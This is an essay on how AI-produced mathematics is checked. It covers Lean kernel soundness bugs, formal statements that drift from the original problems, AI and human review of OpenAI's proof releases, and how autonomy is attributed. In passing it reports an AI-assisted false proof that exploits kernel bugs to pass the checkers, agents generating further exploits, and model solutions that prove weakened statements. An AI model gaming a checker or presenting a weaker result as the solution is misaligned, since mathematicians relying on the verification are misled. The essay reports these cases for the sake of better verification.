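On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, with no gaps, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the disproof passed both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs. It exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handles certain nested data types. Lean's release notes (2026) explain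 that a single proof could exploit both this error and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later, according to their timeline quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

It was one of at least five soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer. Patrick Hulin found an earlier one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for 22 July (2026), that bug did not affect people who used Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more, which the company's internal models had found. Lean's September notes (2026) describe the repairs.

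| Fixed | What was wrong | Protection from other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could trick it | Comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel's checks on nested data types were incomplete | Comparator was vulnerable; nanoda lacked this bug but had another |
| 14 September | Stored answers depended on the order of earlier queries | nanoda catches both known exploits |
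| 14 September | The kernel answered "no" about a malformed term instead of rejecting it | nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would not |
| 14 September | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The three September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary proof would not trigger them by accident. A deliberate search can find exploits, however, and an OpenAI agent produced two different ones for the problem with stored answers after it came to light. The remedy takes little work compared with finding a proof. Anyone can replay an old proof with a repaired version of Lean and with a second and third checker, and a proof that depended on a known bug will then fail. A result that has passed such a replay is about as certain as any in mathematics.

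### Erdős #124 and the easier version

In their survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Tao, warn that a formal translation of a problem can compile, and even be provable, after its meaning has changed. They treat whether the formal statement matches the original problem as a separate question from whether the kernel accepts the proof. The standard cautionary example is Erdős Problem #124. At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, on the problem, and within hours it had found a solution and written it in Lean.

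The problem is about sums of powers. Take whole numbers $3\le d_1<\dots<d_r$ with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of such numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. A copy of Bloom's page at Prime Reboot gives two versions. In the easy version the powers start at $d^0=1$, while in the hard version they start at $d^k$ for some $k \ge 1$ and the numbers $d_1,\dots,d_r$ must have no common factor. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the hard version in 1996 and proved it for 3, 4 and 7. Erdős posed the easy version on his own in two problem collections in 1997.

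Aristotle solved the easy version, and it really is easy. Merge all the powers $d_i^j$ with $j\ge 0$ into one increasing list, and keep the repeats. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries of such a list if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it. Let x be the next entry, and suppose the list so far contains the first $m_i$ powers of $d_i$. They add up to $(d_i^{m_i}-1)/(d_i-1)$. Because x is the smallest power not yet on the list, $d_i^{m_i}\ge x$ for every i. The entries before x therefore add up to at least

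$$(x-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\right)\ge x-1,$$

which is what the criterion requires.

If the powers start at $d^1$ or higher, the same calculation can fall short by a fixed amount, and there are no 1s to fill the gaps. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary. With 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, for example, every sum is even, so no odd number is ever reachable. The 1997 wording has no such condition, so it has a quick answer either way, "yes" if the powers start at 1 and "no" if they start at $d$.

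In the Lean community chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that, "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the problem should confirm the Lean statement and someone should check the literature. A few hours later, Bloom confirmed that the proof correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but added that it appeared not to address the harder question in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

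The mismatch here was between what Erdős wrote in 1997 and what he probably meant, not in the Lean translation. The page was faithful to what he wrote, and Alexeev believed that his formal statement was faithful to the page or slightly stronger. Erdős's intent is uncertain, though. Bloom speculated that Erdős knew the easy argument and had miswritten the question, but Bloom also found it strange that the 1996 paper never mentions such an argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. Google DeepMind's formal library now has two theorems for the problem. One starts the powers at exponent 0 and credits Alexeev and Aristotle, and the other covers every nonzero starting exponent.

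Other problems have split in the same way. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier proof-search agent that resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but unambiguously settled only four of the problems. In #741 the difficulty was the word "density", the fraction of whole numbers that a set contains in the long run. If that fraction doesn't approach a single value, one can use its upper or lower limiting value instead. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density stayed open. Researchers can also weaken a statement by mistake. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, two of the model's solutions answered only a statement weakened in this way. The researchers counted both as failures, although Lean had accepted the proofs.

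### Nine lines for the zeta function

OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function is that $\zeta(s)\ne 0$ whenever the real part of $s$ is greater than 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is only nine lines long. The statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, `riemannZeta`, so OpenAI had little opportunity to change the meaning. Outsiders have also replicated the machine check of the proof.

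A standard definition deserves more trust than a new one because people have already tested it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reports proofs that `riemannZeta` satisfies $\zeta(2)=\pi^2/6$, Euler's product over the primes, and the functional equation, and that it has no zeros with real part 1 or more. A wrong definition would almost certainly have failed one of these tests. A reviewer still has to check small points, such as how Lean treats s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean requires a value. OpenAI's paper also covers a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, so anyone using that part should check that the formal theorem includes it.

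The same project gave Mathlib a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, `RiemannHypothesis`, well before anyone had a proof. This is the best situation for a reviewer, because the people who wrote the statement had no proof to fit it to. The formal statement of #124 was about as short, but checking it depended on knowing what Erdős, who died in 1996, had intended. The Riemann hypothesis avoids that problem because the zeta function has had a single agreed meaning since the nineteenth century.

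### The Navier–Stokes result and the prize wording

With the Navier–Stokes result, the dispute is about which question carries the million-dollar prize. The equations are

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. OpenAI's proof makes a solution break down by choosing f carefully. Most experts write the problem without f, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains, because they assumed it made no difference to whether solutions break down.

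The Clay Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and proving any one of them wins the prize. Two are that smooth solutions always exist when the force f is zero, one for fluid filling all of space and one for a flow that repeats periodically. The other two are that solutions can break down in the same two settings, and there the prover may choose a smooth force. A breakdown with a force therefore fits the wording, and Scientific American concluded that the problem "as written, is solved".

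However, the four statements are not two pairs of opposites, because a well-chosen force could make a solution break down even if unforced solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's theorem does not settle the unforced question. According to Scientific American, the force is so central to the method that nobody knows whether the proof can be extended to work without it. People who call the result a loophole are right that the question they cared about is still open, but the loophole was already in the Clay Institute's text.

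In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's Lean proof with the proof it published in English and conclude that the two do not correspond. They distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem whose formal statement is already right, using the English proof as a guide, and translating the whole text so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. A system can succeed at the first task by changing the argument, and then the Lean check does not show whether the English proof is correct.

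A reader who only wants to know that the theorem is true needs a correct formal statement and an accepted proof, however the English version argues. The formal proof gives no such assurance to a mathematician who wants to borrow a lemma from the English version or learn its method. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no computer can solve. Their result rules out an algorithm that works on every text, but it doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what a short passage means, such as nine lines on the zeta function.

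### Formal coverage of the October release

Roughly 156 of the problems in OpenAI's October release (42%) have a complete Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's own introduction about the rest: "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

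An unformalized paper can also be wrong because a result it relies on is wrong. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either. A complete Lean proof can't have this problem, because the kernel also has to check everything it relies on.

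As of the same date, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The available comparisons are piecemeal. The zeta statement is short enough for anyone to read. OpenAI has published notes on what some of its formalizations cover, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match their mathematics, cites the note for a result on hyperbolic groups. Reviewers can use such notes to decide where to look, but the notes come from the company whose work is under review. The 42% is best understood as the share of problems for which some formal theorem has a complete proof, and in October outsiders had confirmed that the theorem matched the original problem for a much smaller share.

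OpenAI's August release was easier to audit because a reviewer has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists these twelve main formal results, with each one's exact name, location and the axioms it uses. The file's review status is "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the comparison.

### How to review a formal statement

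The strongest check on the translation is for a second person to formalize the problem without seeing the first version. If the two versions look different, someone can try to prove in Lean that each implies the other. A failed attempt often shows exactly which hypothesis one version left out. This check does not help if both people start from the same flawed statement of the problem.

Test cases catch cruder mistakes. A reviewer who tried n = 0, 2 and 4 in Goldbach's conjecture would find the missing hypothesis. For a statement about infinite objects, the reviewer can prove that the definitions hold for an agreed example and fail for a known non-example. The theorems about `riemannZeta` are test cases of this kind.

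A third check is to try to prove or refute the formal statement with little effort. If a supposedly hard conjecture can be settled in a few lines, the formal statement probably misstates it. Yao and colleagues used this check on the 200 formal statements in their benchmark. One AI reviewer compared each statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After at most two rounds of repairs, 139 statements passed both reviews and the other 61 had only minor problems. For 50 problems with known solutions, the researchers also confirmed that the formal statement was provable, using public Lean proofs or recomputed certificates. Those 50 are the most convincing part, because both reviewers were AI systems and two systems can misread a sentence in the same way.

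The last check is to ask whoever posed or collected the problem. Bloom reviewed all the newly translated statements for FrontierMath Erdős and usually chose the hardest reading of ambiguous problems. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) gives authors a similar role when they formalize their own papers. Its report lists every condition the software added and every reading it chose where the text was ambiguous, so the author can object to a specific decision.

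Only some of these checks would have exposed the problem with #124. Two independent translations of the posted sentence would have agreed, and small test cases would have come out true. The warning sign was that a machine proved the statement within hours, and Bloom could explain why only because he knew the 1996 paper. A careful reading and a few test cases may be enough for a famous problem with a settled meaning, but when an obscure problem appears only in two or three old papers, the reviewer has to go back to those papers.

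*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, software that can do part of this work. It takes a paper and its Lean code and reports separately on whether each theorem has a complete proof and whether its formal statement matches the paper's. Fixed rules can settle whether a proof is complete, but deciding whether the statements match takes judgment. AI translations into Lean vary a great deal in quality. Quanta reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta, which claimed to formalize 26 textbooks, was "riddled with errors", but that independent experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and with Axiom Math's more recent work.

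### Correct proofs that teach nothing

David Bessis, a mathematician who now writes about the subject, objects to the whole approach. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematics does not consist of churning out theorems from given rules. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the insight it gives them. People often can't follow a proof that Lean accepts, and may then learn little from it except that the theorem is true. Bessis calls some companies' automatic formalization "AI slop".

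François Charton of Axiom Math replies that software can also translate a Lean proof back into a sketch, a set of lemmas or ordinary prose that a mathematician can work with. In the same article, Bloom compares the change to particle physics, where nobody records the individual data by hand and the field has not suffered. His comparison is more convincing for routine lemmas than for the main idea of a proof, which is what Bessis is afraid of losing.

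Some evidence favours Bessis. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. According to Buckmaster, the language models' English explanation was barely readable, and he and Alpöge began working through the steps one at a time. But the AI proof of Erdős #1196 takes less than a page, and Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's name for the most elegant proof of a theorem. So an AI-generated proof can be as clear as anything a person writes, but passing a check in Lean doesn't indicate that it will be.

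Charton's answer also requires the prose to describe the same argument that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues found that it did not in the Navier–Stokes case, so someone who studied the English version would have learned a different proof from the one the kernel accepted.

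## What expert readers find

Most of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release have no complete Lean proof, so someone has to read them to check whether they are correct. Even a result with a complete Lean proof needs readers who can judge whether its idea is new and explain it to others. How well expert reading works depends on who the readers are and how much time they are willing to spend. The unit distance proof of May 2026 was short and had unusually good readers.

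### The unit distance proof

An internal OpenAI model produced the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in one shot, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the disproof because he knew the number theory involved, and he was soon convinced. Alon, Bloom and colleagues then published their own proof of a few pages in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), followed by a comment from each of the nine authors.

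Erdős's original construction is a square grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers $a+bi$ with integers $a$ and $b$. If an integer $m$ is a sum of two squares in many ways, then many pairs of grid points are $\sqrt m$ apart, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes them one unit apart. A grid of $n$ points gives $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ such pairs, which grows only slightly faster than $n$.

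The model instead used a grid in $f$ complex dimensions. The grid comes from a number field, a number system that extends the fractions by the roots of a polynomial. Let $U$ be the set of grid elements whose $f$ coordinates all have absolute value 1. If $x$ is a grid point and $u$ is in $U$, then $x$ and $x+u$ are one unit apart in every coordinate, so they stay one unit apart when you plot just one coordinate in the plane. A region of fixed size contains at most $A^f$ grid points, which form at least $\tfrac12B^f$ unit pairs, where $A$ and $B$ don't depend on $f$. If $B>A$, the exponent $\log B/\log A$ stays above 1 as $f$ grows, which refutes the conjecture.

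For $B$ to exceed $A$, the set $U$ has to be large. In fields where a fixed prime number splits into as many factors as possible, a pigeonhole argument gives

$$|U|\;\ge\;\frac{(k+1)^f}{h}.$$

Here $k$ can be any positive integer, and $h$, the class number, measures how badly unique factorization fails in the field. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives larger and larger fields in which $h$ is at most $r^{2f}$ for a fixed $r$. Choosing a large enough $k$ then completes the proof.

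According to Thomas Bloom, the AI's original proof was completely valid, but the readers simplified it. The model used many primes, each to the first power, and had to control how all of them split while keeping $r$ small. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a high power of one prime is enough, and the published example uses the prime 101. The model also built its fields in a tower based on the number 3, although one based on 2 is simpler. Nobody knows why it chose 3, but one line of its reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with 2. The published example gives an exponent of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$, which is barely above 1 but enough for a disproof.

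The nine also traced where the ideas came from. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small split primes and the pigeonhole principle in a similar way, but they needed only one element, while this proof requires many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers with infinitely many split primes, more than the model's proof required. Hendrik Lenstra had made error-correcting codes from such towers in the 1980s. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a problem about points in the plane.

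Sawin explains why specialists had little reason to try this. Repeating Erdős's calculation with any fixed field of the right type gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using families of fields of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

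Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the AI's paper doesn't properly cite this earlier work. If a human author left it out, readers would assume the author didn't know it, but a language model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Sorting this out took people who knew the number theory. Several of them, including Wood and Arul Shankar, had never come across the unit distance problem, while Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on it many times. Tim Gowers says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail, so their nine-author paper shouldn't be counted as nine independent checks of every step.

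Gowers comments instead on how hard the proof was to find. He first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample. His group at Cambridge informally measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. The hints here might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the known grid, and to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on the related distinct distances problem. Wood similarly believes that the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it, but nobody had a reason to bring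 them together without that proof.

### Withdrawals and repairs in October

The October release had no such group of readers. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. One of the three concerned the algebraicity of Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. When hundreds of papers cite each other, an error in one can invalidate others, so readers can't treat each paper's correctness as independent of the rest.

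The 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised in the same few days bring the total with known errors to 17, or 2.4% of the release. The true share is almost certainly higher, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers by then. For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, a low count of known errors mostly reflects how little people had read.

The first readers found the papers hard to judge quickly. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months.

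### Eleven papers with a mistake in each

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a more systematic search for errors. They built the program that does it, OSVerify, at Stanford, and they also ran the reviews described here. OSVerify uses language models as referees and is based on the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. Its proposer splits a proof in two, splits the halves again and looks for errors in every piece with the whole text in view. Its validator takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it, several times over, as not an error, a minor error or a substantial error. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any single error are "substantial".

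The aim is to save experts' time without throwing away correct proofs. Let $p$ be the share of candidate proofs that are correct, $t$ the share of wrong ones that the filter rejects and $q$ the share of correct ones that it rejects by mistake. For each correct proof that gets through, an expert has to read on average

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-q)}$$

proofs. Nie and colleagues tested the filter on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong. They deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the referee. The last column below assumes that one candidate in 20 is correct and that each filter loses 5% of the correct ones.

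| Filter | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Vote of 16 AI judgments | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 |

These rejection rates are probably a little better than they would be on new solutions, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same solutions they scored. Even the best version let through 38% of the wrong proofs. An expert can check a specific error that OSVerify reports, but a pass from a filter like this is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

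For real papers, the team switched to stronger models. It reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in their area, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Liu, one of the people behind OSVerify, lists four-dimensional Kakeya sets and quantum geometric Langlands among the topics. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions survived revision. The 11 preprints probably weren't a random sample of the release, since all were about central problems. If they had been, one could be 95% confident that more than three quarters of the papers in the release contain such a mistake.

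In another AI-assisted manuscript, Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to try to prove a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer about two bases in representation theory. Codex had reviewed the draft before OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the error, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error, which broke the proof.

The Manin constant is a number attached to an elliptic curve, and a conjecture about its value had been open for more than 50 years. Zhuoni Chi, Shurui Liu and Ping Nie wrote an AI-assisted proof. They missed an error in an early draft, and twelve rounds of AI review, some by Codex running on GPT-6 Astra and the rest by two Claude models, also failed to catch it. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the error and suggested how to repair the three passages that depended on it.

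If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 50% chance of catching that error, all 12 would miss it only about once in 4,000 cases. More likely, each round had a small chance of catching it, or whatever made one round miss it tended to make the others miss it too. Either way, 12 AI reviews that find nothing are much weaker evidence than they sound. Changing how the reviewer worked helped more than repeating the review. This is only one case, however, and Liu helped write both the draft and the program. The 11 preprints are better evidence because OpenAI wrote them.

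### Errors in human papers

Mathematicians don't have good figures on how often their own published proofs are wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects the available evidence, describes nearly all of it as anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results in the papers it covered were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Another mathematician put the share of seriously flawed papers at about 1%. These guesses differ so widely partly because a proof can be wrong as written and still be easy to fix.

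David Hilbert's papers had many errors of that sort. When German publishers planned his collected works, they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the papers, and she spent three years on them. According to Gian-Carlo Rota, she repaired every error without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in the formulas, derivations, figures and tables of AI research papers. It found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The average is somewhat too high if it includes the false alarms, but the typical paper still has several real mistakes.

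By this standard, a mistake in each of 11 long mathematics papers is unremarkable. The main conclusions survived, as Hilbert's mostly did. OSVerify also found errors in papers published in leading mathematics journals, but Nie and colleagues don't say how often. A fair comparison would require running the same program with the same settings on human preprints of similar length and ambition. Until someone does that, the 11 reviews are a good reason not to rely on an individual lemma in an unformalized OpenAI paper, but they don't show that the company's model is more error-prone than a human author.

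### A second proof

Another way to check a theorem is to prove it again. According to Liu, Anthropic reported a few days after OpenAI's announcement that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof of the unit distance conjecture. If two arguments are separate, an error in one doesn't invalidate the other. They can still share a mistake, such as by relying on the same faulty theorem. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's claim that its model had not seen the first proof.

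The version by Alon and colleagues offers some of the same protection. They used a single prime where the model used many, and a simpler tower, so an error in how the model handled its primes or its tower would not have affected their theorem. Their version is less independent than a new discovery because they started from the AI's proof, but readers can see exactly how the two arguments differ.

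Mathematicians also test a proof when they build on it, because adapting an argument requires understanding why each step is there. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two others had posted *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the nine-author paper. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) followed in July. This kind of checking happens only if other people want to use the result, so most of the October papers probably won't receive it.

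### Why reading has become the bottleneck

Tao divides the path from an open problem to established mathematics into five stages:

1. **Generation.** Someone, or some machine, produces a proof.
2. **Verification.** People or software confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion and acceptance.** Other mathematicians work through the result and start to use it. Editors and referees do much of this work, mostly as volunteers.
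5. **Canonicalization.** The field finds the most natural form of the theorem and the right proof of it, which may not be the first one, and puts both into its textbooks.

AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest. In Tao's view, its record on exposition is mixed. The spelling and formatting are nearly flawless, but the text often spends too long on trivial points and too little on the new ideas. The text can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to reveal which steps they found difficult, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from this where to slow down. The fourth stage depends on other people, so authors can't speed it up much however good their tools are. Tao expects unread proofs to pile up between the stages and calls the result "proof indigestion".

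If a specialist needed two weeks to read one of the October manuscripts properly, reading all 722 would take one person nearly 30 years. Two weeks is only a guess, and would be optimistic for the longest manuscripts. The model needed the equivalent of about three hours for an average result. Many specialists can work in parallel, but each paper has only a few suitable readers, and they have their own research to do. Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warns that people who publish AI solutions without checking them can shift a lot of work onto everyone else.

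A proof's length also affects how readily experts check it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks that checking the unit distance proof went fairly smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time if it had been a bit longer. A much longer example is the 108-page manuscript that Levent Alpöge posted in August with an internal version of Claude. It answers a 1947 question of Heinz Hopf's by constructing a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Philip Engel has since written a self-contained account, and Boris Alexeev has formalized the proof in Lean. According to Liu, experts were still scrutinizing it in November.

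Readers also need the whole proof. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force, the case that OpenAI's September theorem had left open. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu notes that they had not released the numerical part and that nobody had checked the proof independently.

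Tao would let AI tools screen journal submissions for missing attribution, poor verification or incoherent writing, but would keep human referees. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he has also proposed separate places for machine-made mathematics, such as libraries of rough proofs that people then refine. That could make more proofs usable, though people would still have to choose which ones to refine.

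### What readers add to a Lean proof

Readers sometimes recognize an idea because it is their own. Roman Sauer's favourite method is to replace a manifold, the higher-dimensional analogue of a surface, with an object from ergodic theory. He told Proofs and Prompts that two OpenAI solutions to very different problems use this method and two papers that had developed it, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The kernel would accept those proofs whether or not anyone noticed the connection. Missing credit can also be easy to spot. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a mathematician points to a relevant 2016 paper that OpenAI had not cited, which was the first result of a simple Google search.

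Readers can also judge what a theorem is good for. Bloom asks whether any AI proof has taught us something new about the problem, and he answers "a moderated yes" for the unit distance proof. The proof shows that number theory has far more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected, but it doesn't provide the new geometric tools that proving the conjecture would probably have required.

Such judgments are subjective, and people sometimes make them before reading much. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, saw nearly all the major open problems in the field on OpenAI's list, while others said the solved problems in their own areas weren't so important. The set theorist behind *Blog posts from 2026* was unimpressed by OpenAI's preprint on the Partition Principle, a statement related to the axiom of choice, and did not intend to read the Lean proof. That is reasonable for someone who cares about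 insight, but it isn't evidence about whether the theorem is true. Experts can misjudge correctness too. In the First Proof test, OpenAI had to drop one solution it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

A company that chooses its own reviewers can choose sympathetic ones and keep quiet about a proof they reject. OpenAI asked Litt to check the unit distance proof, and Gowers first heard of it from Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI. But the nine were not uncritical. In the same paper, Wood complained about the citations and pointed out that readers never see the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Their favourable verdict deserves weight partly because they published their reasons and a complete proof that anyone can check. A claim that "experts have confirmed the result" deserves much less weight when the announcement doesn't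 identify the experts or what they read.

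## How much of the work people did

A good referee can often tell whether the idea in a proof is new, but the finished text doesn't show whether a person or the AI system had it. The paper would look the same if someone had typed the key lemma into a chat window, or had read forty outputs and kept the only good one. Evidence about who did the work has to come from records of how the proof was produced, or from running the system again.

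### Where people can help

People can contribute to an AI result at several points:

1. They choose the problem. Most open problems still defeat current models, so it helps a lot if someone with good judgement, or good gossip, picks one that is within reach.
2. They decide exactly what the problem says. With Erdős #124, the choice of starting exponent made the difference between an easy exercise and an open question.
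3. They suggest a method, a lemma or a paper to read.
4. They steer between attempts, as Ernest Ryu did when he fed the correct parts of ChatGPT's failed proofs back to it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's first attempt at the First Proof questions included human prompting that broke the test's rules.
5. They pick the output. For some of those questions OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment".
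6. They repair the proof and write it up.

A result is usually called autonomous if people supplied the problem and a generic prompt but no mathematical ideas. It still counts if people chose the problem or tidied the final text, but not if they suggested a method. Steering the model and picking among its outputs are harder to classify, because a person can pass on a lot of information this way without stating any mathematics. "That proof is wrong, try again" contains no mathematical idea, but a model told this at the right moments will do better than one that isn't. The same feedback requires no human judgement if it comes from Lean instead of a mathematician.

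### Erdős #728

People contributed to the solution of Erdős #728 at several of these points, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a write-up by Nat Sothanaphan, calls #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system.

The problem is to determine how large $k=a+b-n$ can be when $a$, $b$ and $n$ are whole numbers for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,k!$. Without further conditions this is trivial, because if $a=n$ then $k=b$, the two products are equal, and $b$ can be as large as you like. One way to exclude these cases is to require that $a$ and $b$ are at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. But the wording on Bloom's site was vague, and nobody was sure which version Erdős had intended.

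The final theorem is that for any constants $0<C_1<C_2$ there are infinitely many examples with $k$ between $C_1\log n$ and $C_2\log n$. The proof takes $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, which turns the condition into

$$\binom{m+k}{k}\;\Big|\;\binom{2m}{m}.$$

The number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of carries when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$ (Kummer's theorem). So you need an $m$ that produces many carries for every prime up to $2k$, while none of the numbers $m+1,\dots,m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of any of these primes. Larger primes cause no trouble. A counting argument shows that at least one $m$ between $M$ and $2M$ meets both conditions.

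Kevin Barreto announced a first proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle had turned it into Lean. Participants in the site's forum then noticed the vagueness and agreed on which version was the real problem, and that Barreto's proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to prove that version. The model produced a new argument, Barreto ran Aristotle on it, and by 6 January he had a formal proof.

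Some people thought this second argument used a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result wasn't autonomous. Barreto explained that the argument didn't use one, and Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, which helped settle the matter. KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved, searched the literature and found none this time.

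Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. After that, Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable argument from the Lean code. ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and Sothanaphan checked everything by hand and rewrote many passages.

As far as anyone knows, none of these people supplied a step of the original proof, so "autonomous" is a fair label. But it leaves out that the forum gave the model a more precise target after people found its first attempt inadequate. Pasting the site's original wording into ChatGPT might well have produced only the partial result. The evidence that no human idea went into the proof was mostly Barreto's word, with Tao's support. That was probably good enough for a problem of this size, but a complete log of the conversation would have been better evidence.

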